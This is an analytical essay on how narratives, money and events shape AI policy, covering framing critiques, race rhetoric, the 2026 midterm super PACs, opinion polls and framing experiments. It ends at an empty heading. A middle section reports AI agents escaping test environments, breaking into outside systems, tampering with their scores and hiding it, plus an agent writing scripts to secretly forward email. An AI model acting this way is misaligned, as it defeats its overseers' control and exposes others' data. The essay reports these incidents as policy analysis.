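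Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the same neglect in research. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found almost nothing about who owns the technology, what infrastructure it needs or how politics affects it. That is a fair criticism of those papers, but the sample can't show whether research on bias or labour lost anything, because they searched for terms such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI" and left out articles that mentioned the subject only briefly. They acknowledge that critical scholars seem to publish elsewhere.

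They also treat SB 1047, a California bill, as a sign of how far the extinction narrative has spread. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised a public statement on extinction risk, helped to draft it. The bill would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made companies liable, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Even if the bill was aimed at the wrong dangers, those provisions were safeguards, which makes it an odd example of speculation taking their place.

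Warnings about the future can justify duties in the present, and politicians have used them that way. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by demanding a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence, and said that Congress could not wait until 2027. The industry members in Brussels did not welcome a red line against uncontrollable AI, though they might have if they had seen the subject as a useful distraction.

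O'Sullivan's remedies include requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Many people who fear a loss of control would support both. His remaining disagreement with them is about which safeguards should come first, and it is serious because a test for catastrophic capabilities does not help a warehouse worker.

### An unstoppable technology

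The FrameWorks Institute, which researches how to communicate about social issues, warns that describing AI as an unstoppable force makes regulation seem futile. According to the AI Now Institute, government officials have an excuse "to sit on their hands" if they believe that when one company doesn't build artificial general intelligence, another will.

O'Sullivan describes how the belief could make itself true. Investors pay for the technology they expect to win, researchers join the companies with the money, and other approaches to AI decline. The forecast then looks accurate because it attracted resources. He adds that forecasters have long placed human-level AI five to twenty years away, which is near enough to attract investment and far enough to postpone accountability. The political scientist Henry Farrell criticizes the style of reasoning in *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral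 Thought Experiments*, a post in his newsletter Programmable Mutter. He says people start from an imagined future in which either humans master the machines or the machines master humans, and then treat present concerns as important only if they make one outcome more likely.

AI Now gives a good historical example of an urgent but fruitless race. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI, and the programme failed even by its own standards. AI Now is less convincing when it relies on a survey from early 2025, in which 76 per cent of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and the case against inevitability doesn't depend on the survey, since many countries ban human cloning without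 claiming that it is impossible.

Some officials refuse rules because a rival would build the technology anyway, and in experiments, people who read that AI is unstoppable lose interest in regulating it. Both support the inevitability argument. But many of the people most convinced that superintelligence is coming are also among those who most want laws, which counts against the argument. MIRI, for example, campaigns for a halt. Wang warned that superintelligence was arriving and, in the same post, urged the industry to question the assumption that it is inevitable. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, gave Congress "maybe a year" to act.

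The inevitability argument is much stronger against the race narrative than against the loss-of-control narrative. The claim that someone else will build transformative AI anyway is a reason not to legislate, while the warning that we will lose control of it unless we act is a reason to legislate.

### Words that hide the people responsible

In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, replied that such language misdirects public concern and derails law. Sinha's clearest example is "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements. The word suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth but has briefly failed to. But a language model produces true and false statements in the same way, by predicting likely text. The difference could matter to a regulator, because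 a temporary fault needs a repair, whereas a product that is unreliable by design may need limits on the uses companies can sell it for.

Others object to broader terms. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, although people use the idea to decide who gets resources. Mueller (2025), in *It's Just Distributed Computing*, argues that what people call AI is a set of applications in a much larger system of devices, networks, data and software. On his view, a law that treats AI as a single thing has the wrong target.

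The word "rogue" matters most because it affects who gets blamed. A columnist for ITWeb, a South African technology site, points out that people gave the system its permissions, access and operating conditions. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, says the same about OpenAI agents that got into American and Australian government databases, and thinks nobody had restricted them from doing so. His argument fits those cases better than the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents did get past barriers. Ann Dooms, a professor at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, criticized the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the Hugging Face agents as three successive "AI civilisations" whose members sacrificed themselves.

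If these critics are right, people who read that an agent went rogue will tend to blame the developer less than people who read that a company's test failed, and legislators who use the first kind of language will tend to propose weaker duties for developers. The state legislators who spoke of a "warning shot" are a counterexample, since they wanted developers to do more. The critics' claim is also doubtful because a newspaper can report that a dog attacked a child without leading anyone to think that the owner is blameless.

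Sinha's preferred description can mislead too. "Probabilistic text-prediction engine" reasonably describes how a language model produces each word, but it leaves out that an agent built on such a model can run a program, see it fail and try something else. A regulator who pictured only text prediction might never think of requiring a secure test environment.

### What the 2026 incidents change

When O'Sullivan dismissed "hypothetical machine gods" in December 2025, he could reasonably say that existing systems were causing actual suffering while superintelligence was theoretical. The incidents that followed fall between the two. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes what outside investigators found about the July break-ins by OpenAI's agents. The company had put the agents in separate test environments and expected them to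 work alone on tasks, some of which were effectively impossible. The agents found a way to communicate, divided the work, tried to interfere with their scores, and in some cases tried to conceal what they had done.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that definition, loss of control is no longer hypothetical. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* also concludes that the control risks "are not hypothetical".

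The evidence for extinction is much weaker. The agents were trying to pass a test, and people eventually contained them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* compares the break-in with the Morris Worm of 1988, a student's experiment that infected a tenth of the machines on the internet. That accident prompted government and industry to prepare for deliberate attacks. The ITWeb columnist would look first for excessive permissions, exposed credentials and poor supervision.

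Poor security does not explain everything. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. The company suspected, but was not sure, that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. Tighter permissions might have made the scripts harmless, but they would not have shown why the agent wrote them.

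A critic can still say that human extinction is only a forecast, but can no longer say that about loss of control. This weakens the diversion argument, because a duty to contain agents would protect companies that have already suffered break-ins. It strengthens the misdescription argument, because the word "rogue" could now help a company avoid blame for real damage.

### Whether the critics have a frame of their own

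People who defend warnings about superintelligence can rightly answer that the critics are also framing the issue, by Entman's definition. O'Sullivan presents concentrated power as the problem and technology companies as the cause, condemns their caution as "safety theatre", and recommends democratic control. He does this openly, calling the projects he admires, such as data trusts run by workers, "alternative imaginaries". Narayanan and Kapoor describe "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They admit in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they kept "normal" because they thought the plainer title would not get their message across.

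Most of the critics object to particular frames because of what those frames omit, usually the owners, the workers and the people who could have decided otherwise. Objecting to framing as such would be self-defeating, since nobody can describe AI without selecting some features and leaving out others. Judging a frame by what it omits is legitimate, but the same standard applies to the critics. A frame that treats every warning about control as marketing, for example, omits what the agents did in July.

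The reply that everyone has a frame works against a critic who claims to be neutral, but it doesn't make all frames equally good. Every frame leaves things out, and some also get facts wrong.

Farrell takes the most consistent position, in *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*. He argues that any metaphor discards information, and that "machine gods" discards so much that the only question left is whether the gods will be kind. He would rather see AI as a social and cultural technology, a way for people to organise and pass on what others have made. He admits that he has his "own dog in this fight", but he wants several frames in use at once, not only his, because he thinks nobody understands the technology well enough to rely on one.

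It is less clear whether "institutions first" can do without a narrative. A legislator can write the rule without one: "Developers must contain autonomous agents during tests, an authority will inspect the tests, and it will fine developers who fail." But someone will ask why the rule covers agents and not other software, why the developer should pay, and why the inspectors would do better than the company. The answers will need the elements of a narrative: a danger, people who caused it, and an institution that can prevent it.

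The ITWeb column shows how quickly this happens. It starts with plain questions about who approves a system and who checks its outputs, then turns to the Y2K computer scare, the tobacco industry and the Cuban Missile Crisis. By the end, it describes the "gravest existential threat" as powerful technology in the hands of leaders with more ambition than judgement, and says democratic institutions should restrain them. The columnist uses Y2K to show that alarm made a repairable problem look uncontrollable, but another writer could argue that alarm got the problem repaired.

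Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* gives a calmer account, in which AI can get clear standards as railways, aviation and nuclear energy all did. It doesn't mention the people who were hurt before those standards existed.

Institutionalists therefore need a story to get a safeguard adopted, but they need it much less to keep the safeguard working. An aviation inspector can ground an unsafe aircraft without having a view on the future of flight, and the airline must obey even if it thinks the danger is exaggerated. An AI inspector with similar powers could be useful both to people who fear superintelligence and to people who think the idea is absurd, although they would still disagree about priorities, such as whether to inspect laboratories or warehouses first.

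## The case that interests and events decide policy and stories follow

Some people think AI laws pass or fail because of who has money, who holds office and what has just gone wrong, and that politicians pick a narrative afterwards to justify the result. For example, a senator whose state depends on a factory that sells chips to China will oppose export controls and argue that America wins the AI race by selling to everyone. If the factory closed, the same senator could support controls and argue that America wins by keeping its chips at home.

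The strict form of this view, that stories have no effect on policy, conflicts with the displacement criticism, though someone who distrusts AI companies may be tempted by both. A critic who says that an ethics pledge prevented a law is claiming that the pledge had an effect. On the strict view, the company's lobbyists would have stopped the law without the pledge. A milder view, that stories affect policy when powerful people use them, is compatible with displacement, but anyone who adopts it gives up the claim that stories merely follow.

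### How companies sold the race

The best-documented example is the race narrative. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces OpenAI's use of it to 2017, when Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public funding so that his company could match it. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, marked President Trump's inauguration in 2025 with a full-page newspaper advertisement saying "America Must Win the AI War".

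Several of these companies stood to gain. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts, with Palantir's worth up to 10 billion dollars. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

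Companies' views on how to win the AI race also tend to match their commercial interests. Nvidia, which makes chips, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips, wants tight export controls. The Biden administration used the race to justify keeping advanced chips from China, while the Trump administration used it to justify removing domestic rules and spreading American technology abroad. The race narrative alone cannot explain this shift from restricting technology exports to promoting them.

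But parts of the same history suggest that beliefs mattered. According to Transformer, the officials behind the chip controls of October 2022 included a former researcher on existential risk. After the release of ChatGPT, senior officials worried that artificial general intelligence was close and would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling to China, but it failed to prevent the controls. As late as March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI strategy, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World (2025), even though some had money at stake.

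Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the research organisations the article names as influences on Biden's policy. The article also draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it does not independently support his earlier warning about race rhetoric.

### Narrative power

Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* describes corporate "narrative power" as firms' use of storytelling and their own standing to make one way of talking about AI seem natural and to influence what researchers study.

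AI companies' power over policy has a material basis. A few companies own most of the computing capacity that advanced AI requires, and universities have to rent it from them. In 2023, industry released 51 major machine-learning models and academia released 15. Governments that have outsourced their technology for decades have few experts of their own, so they ask executives who have a commercial interest in the answer. When Senator Chuck Schumer held a closed meeting in September 2023 on how Congress should regulate AI, 13 of the 22 reported guests were technology CEOs. At a hearing that year, another senator invited OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to tell the committee what rules to implement.

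If this account is right, a government that bought its own computers and hired its own engineers would become less receptive to corporate stories, even if nobody offered it a better one. The guest lists don't establish this, because they show who attended but not whether the guests changed anyone's mind. Congress passed no general AI law after Schumer's meeting, but some of the guests may have preferred that outcome.

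### What money bought in the midterms

The role of money can be seen more directly in the congressional elections of November 2026, when two networks of super PACs campaigned over AI. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation, while Public First, whose donors include Dario Amodei, wanted stricter rules.

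Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal election records that the two networks spent 50.7 million dollars on the primaries. Of that, 21.3 million went on the race of one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was seeking a Democratic nomination for Congress. Bores lost, although the network supporting him outspent the one opposing him. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which counts slightly more money in that race, reports that Public First spent 15 million dollars supporting him and Leading the Future spent 8 million opposing him.

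Winning also had drawbacks for the networks. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of 25 million dollars to Leading the Future. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). By late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

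Public First says it spent more than 63 million dollars over the campaign, and Leading the Future spent at least 54 million. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats and would probably have won without help. Leading the Future also spent 4.1 million dollars on a Senate race in South Carolina and lost. In Florida, it spent over 2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

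These totals measure spending on candidates, whatever the advertisements were about. They also leave out some messages, because Leading the Future has a non-profit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

Money did not reliably win elections in the midterms, but a donor who wants no new law doesn't need to win many. A federal bill has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and then avoid a presidential veto, so opponents only have to block it at one of these steps. The midterm results are poor evidence that money controls voters, and we can learn little from them about how well money stops bills.

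### What the public wants and what Congress has passed

Most Americans say they want more regulation of AI, though the share varies by poll. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University (2026) asked adults whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not". About three-quarters of the sample, which Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) puts at 1,397 people, said it was not. In the summer the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) let people answer that the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount, and 65 per cent chose "too little" (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*). A June poll of 2,585 people for The Center Square offered similar answers, but only 45 per cent of registered voters said "too little".

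A question with two answers has no option for people who are roughly satisfied but would not object to more, which may explain part of Quinnipiac's higher figure. It cannot explain the 20-point gap between the other two polls. About a fifth of The Center Square's voters chose none of its three main answers, so how each poll handled undecided people probably matters too, as do differences in who took part.

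Polls about China seem to conflict even more. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 Americans surveyed in spring 2025 rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by Change Research from 3 to 7 April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China.

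The two results are compatible. RAND asked about leadership by itself, so a person could give leadership an 8 and safety a 9. Change Research made people choose, though its own March 2025 survey had found majorities for both keeping America's lead and stricter rules. RAND did not ask people to rank winning the race against anything else, so it went too far in concluding that Americans see it as a top national priority. The Change Research question was also biased, because it mentioned only a potential loss of the lead. Voters might have answered differently if it had said that China would gain a military advantage.

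The answer options matter as well. In June 2026 Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to lead in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Forty-three per cent thought it extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too or not at all important. A politician could truthfully say that 77 per cent of Americans think leadership matters, or that fewer than half think it matters a great deal.

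Demand for some kind of safeguard persists despite these differences. In September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Yet Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Congress had legislated on narrower subjects, as in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent. Members had written many bills on advanced AI but had not agreed on the main ideas, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

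Lobbying is one explanation for this gap, but the industry has also lost important fights. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill that a technology trade group had asked him to veto. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports both defeats. The Senate defeat fits the idea that blocking a law is easier than passing one, because the industry needed a new law. Connecticut fits less well, because the industry only had to stop a bill there.

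Delay may also explain some of the gap. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56 per cent of voters. The Congress they elected does not sit until January 2027. Even then, the 56 Democratic senators will need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and probably President Trump's signature. If they fail, that alone will not show whether money, the Senate's rules or the president was responsible.

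### Accidents and scandals

People who think events shape policy more than stories or money do can point to two cases from 2026. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to export two of its models, after researchers had found ways around their safety guardrails. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes this as the first direct use of American export controls on the weights of AI models. In September Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax". Companies then disclosed more break-ins by their AI agents, and on 29 September he signed a voluntary safety accord with the leading executives (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The break-ins may have changed his mind, but so may Amodei's call for a slowdown that month or the election five weeks away.

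The clearest case is US policy on chip exports to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Then in late October 2026 a scandal broke over Huang's relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Within a month the Commerce Department addressed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad, and put the woman's former employer on a trade blacklist. Leaders of both parties in the House supported tighter chip controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes these events as successful lobbying followed by a shock, and neither required a new theory of AI.

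The scandal affected chip policy because people understood it through an existing story, the race narrative. If officials had not already believed that Chinese access to advanced chips was dangerous, it would have remained a matter for Nvidia's board and the tabloids.

A single event can also lead to very different policies. After the release of ChatGPT, the European Union added binding duties for general-purpose models to its AI Act, China issued rules for public generative AI services, and the United States relied at first on voluntary commitments from companies. This is good evidence against the view that events alone decide policy, but weaker evidence against the view that events and interests decide it together, because the three powers had different interests. The United States had most of the leading companies, Europe had few, and the Chinese government wanted to control what chatbots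 said about politics. Responses within the United States in September 2026 varied almost as much. The White House chose the accord, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, and Florida tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails.

### Would companies pay for idle stories?

Companies spend millions telling the public and politicians what AI means. This is a reasonable argument that stories have some effect, but it shows only that companies expect them to. Companies can be wrong, as Leading the Future's donors seem to have been in South Carolina. They may also spend mainly because their rivals do, or because donating gives them access to politicians, whatever the advertisements say.

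A deeper difficulty is that interests depend partly on beliefs. A government that expects the first artificial general intelligence to bring permanent dominance has a strong interest in keeping chips from its rival. Some of Trump's advisers reject that expectation. They think winning means having the world run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips. Transformer shows how this difference in belief fits the difference in policy, but also that these advisers had close ties to technology investors, so their beliefs may have followed their interests.

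Anyone who explains policy by interests should say beforehand what those interests are. Nvidia's opposition to export controls is easy to predict from its sales, but Anthropic's support for regulation is harder to predict. An observer could say that Anthropic wants to burden smaller competitors, but if it had opposed regulation, the same observer could have said that it wanted to avoid the expense. Because interests could explain either position, the one Anthropic took doesn't test the explanation.

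The four views lead to different expectations about the public, the law and the fate of agreed words.

| View | Do frames move the public? | Do narratives reach the law? | Do agreed words become rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding is part of governance | Yes, and people who see a different problem want a different remedy | A story appears in drafts before the decision, and its categories survive in the text | Often, as more governments and companies come to expect the same conduct |
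| A common moral framework, or agreement on conduct, is necessary | People with different values accept the same rule for different reasons | Laws converge where values or practical aims overlap, and diverge elsewhere | Yes where the duty is precise, rarely where the parties agreed only on a principle |
| Framing displaces safeguards | Pledges and distant dangers reduce demand for rules on present harms | Legislators drop or soften bills and cite pledges or future risks as the reason | Seldom, and laws come later or weaker where companies have made pledges |
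| Interests and events decide | Perhaps, but incidents matter more and opinion alone changes little | Policy changes after a shift in money, office or events, and the story changes afterwards | Only when powerful actors gain from it or a shock makes refusal costly |

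## Whether frames change what the public believes and wants

People who hope a better story will improve AI policy, or fear a bad one will ruin it, usually assume that stories change what the public believes or wants. Researchers can test this assumption more directly than most claims about narratives, by giving people a story and then questioning them. Several teams have done so for AI.

### How a framing experiment works

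Comparing a newspaper's readers with other people can't establish whether its alarming coverage of AI makes readers favour stricter rules, because people who were already worried may have chosen that newspaper. A framing experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who reads what. Researchers might recruit 2,000 people and assign half of them to read an article about the dangers of AI, while the other half, the control group, don't read it. The two groups should be alike on average in age, politics and earlier worries, so if their support for stricter rules later differs, the article is the likely cause.

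The effect size is the difference between the groups' average answers. If support for regulation on a seven-point scale averages 5.2 among the readers and 5.0 in the control group, the effect is 0.2 points. One reader in five moving up a point, with nobody else changing, would produce an effect of that size.

Small differences also arise by chance. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error in this example is about 0.13 points either way, so the true effect probably lies between 0.07 and 0.33. With only 100 people in each group, the margin would be about 0.4 points, and the newspaper could conclude very little from a difference of 0.2.

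Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the situation is still artificial. People typically read a message once and answer questions a few minutes later, so the researchers can't tell whether the effect would last until an election. They also see no opposing argument, whereas someone who reads in the newspaper that AI will destroy jobs may soon read that it will create them. And participants only state their preferences, and ticking "strongly support" is easier than attending a meeting or voting against one's usual party.

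These limits don't all exaggerate the power of frames. Years of repetition may change people more than a single article can.

### Good news, bad news and the arms race

Some of the largest effects come from a university-funded experiment on 3,165 Americans, run in May 2024 and published in *Science Communication* in 2025. Everyone read a short definition of AI, and the control group read nothing more. A second group also read a 426-word mock news article about how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. A third read an article of similar length on the same subjects that warned, for instance, that students might stop learning to write.

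Both articles changed people's expectations of AI much more than their views on regulation. The article about risks made expectations of AI's effects on daily life more negative by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, twice the 0.40-point improvement from the article about benefits. The article about risks also lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, but raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. The article about benefits had no detectable effect on views about regulation.

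These effects may be inflated because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. This rule removed impatient people from the two article groups but not from the control group, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable. After all exclusions, the control group had 1,330 people and the article groups had 829 and 877, though the researchers may have planned part of that difference.

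The length of a message may matter too. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) used single-sentence messages, and support for developing AI hardly changed. It was 58 per cent with no message, 59 per cent after a sentence about AI's promise and 55 per cent after one that mentioned the end of humanity. The longer articles had larger effects, but they combined many arguments, so we can't tell which argument caused those effects.

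Good news about AI can reduce support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. This conflicts with the *Science Communication* result, in which good news left views on regulation unchanged. Perhaps an argument that AI helps with one problem weakens the case for rules about that problem, while general praise leaves people's other reasons for wanting rules intact, but neither experiment tested this.

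Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the race narrative early, in a survey published in 2019 and described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told all their American respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some respondents then read a short article with one of three messages. In the first, a national security official urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third combined the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

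Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent, but doesn't say what this is a percentage of. The nationalist article did not increase support for military investment, and none of the articles clearly increased support for cooperating with China. Oddly, Hawking's warning had no clear effect, though it described the same danger as Musk's. The speaker may have mattered, or Hawking's appeal to common humanity may have distracted readers from the policy choice. With three messages and two policy questions, one positive result could also be chance.

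The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because, by April 2026, most voters in the poll Swartz reported already preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead to China. There may be fewer people left for a warning about the race to persuade. The warning's effect may also depend on party. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 54 per cent of Republicans but only 34 per cent of Democrats considered it important for the country to lead in AI. A message that pushed the two parties in opposite directions could appear to have no effect on average.

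### Messages tested for campaigners

Some of the most detailed research comes from organisations that want to change public opinion. That aim affects which messages they test and what they count as success, though it doesn't make their results wrong.

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates who want AI to serve the public interest. The institute wants people to see bias in AI as a matter of social justice and to support regulation. Its research included 8,255 people in the United States, of whom 7,867 took part in three waves of survey experiments. Each read one of 32 short messages or, in the control groups, no message. The messages included definitions of AI, appeals to fairness or justice, complaints about corporate power, and metaphors in which AI "echoes" or "amplifies" society's biases.

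The messages had modest effects. A message that AI amplifies bias led to about 4 per cent less agreement that AI is unbiased. A message that AI echoes the interests of powerful people led to 6.5 per cent more agreement that biased generative AI does harm, compared with less than 2 per cent more for a version that mentioned only bias. Explaining how people design, train and monitor AI reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by roughly 4 to 6 per cent.

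The survey questions closely resembled the messages. People who read one message learned that biased AI causes real harm, mostly to Black, Brown and low-income communities, and then answered whether biased AI can harm racial and ethnic minorities. Someone who agreed might have changed their mind, or might have remembered what they had just read. The surveys also included questions about specific policies, such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI harms them, but the graphs the institute published with its recommendations show no effect on support for policies.

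Some apparent effects may also be due to chance, because the study tested 32 messages. If none of them had any effect and the researchers compared each with a control group on five sets of questions, about eight of the 160 comparisons would still be statistically significant by chance. The FrameWorks Institute describes no correction for this. It also dates the experiments to between July 2022 and March 2023, but says it refined the messages after focus groups held in August 2023, so at least one date seems to be wrong. If the earlier dates are right, most of the surveys took place before the 2023 campaign to pause AI development.

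Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also wanted to help campaigners. They work at the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of human extinction seriously and want the public to demand rules that would reduce it. But they doubt that talking about extinction will create that demand, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced.

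In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst overall. The researchers say in their summary that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in their results it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

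This method is good at ranking messages that people might otherwise all rate highly, because it forces them to choose. However, it can't show that any message changed anyone's mind, because there was no control group. Someone who found all four messages unconvincing still had to choose one as the most compelling. Existential risk might have come last and still made people more worried. The ranking also depends on wording. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme.

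The two organisations' advice partly conflicts. The FrameWorks Institute recommends presenting AI as an issue of power and social justice, but respondents in Trippenbach's test tended to choose the inequality messages as the least persuasive. Both results could be correct, because an explanation of bias can teach people something new and still motivate them less than a threat to their job. An advocate would have to decide whether to aim to inform people or to move them to act.

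### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out other worries

Critics who say that talk of AI's distant dangers diverts attention from its present harms could mean either that ordinary people stop caring about those harms or that governments, funders and newspapers spend less time and money on them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested only the effect on individuals.

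Three online experiments between February and June 2024 included 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. The control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

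The catastrophic headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up a point. People in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the potential impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

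The evidence on distraction was mixed. In the first experiment, the catastrophic headlines increased the belief that AI could cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, the opposite of what the critics expect. In the second, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment instead found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

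The study's title therefore slightly overstates the finding. The published figures for the third experiment imply that the true effect on the perceived impact of immediate harms lay roughly between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

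Timing also limits what the experiments can show. All the participants, including the control group, had lived through 2023, when the pause letter and warnings about extinction were widely reported. If that coverage had already distracted people, five more headlines might have added little. The experiments measured the effect of a few extra headlines in 2024, which could differ from the effect of the whole campaign.

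Framing may also displace concern about distant harms. According to the FrameWorks Institute, participants in focus groups and interviews who had thought AI might one day "take over" seemed reassured when they read that it has no consciousness. The institute welcomes this because it believes people can concentrate on what they can control when their existential fears are in the background. The groups were small and there was no control group, but the evidence shows that advocates concerned with present harms sometimes deliberately turn attention away from distant ones. The reassurance is also doubtful, because an AI agent can break into a computer system whether or not it is conscious.

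### Why institutions may behave differently

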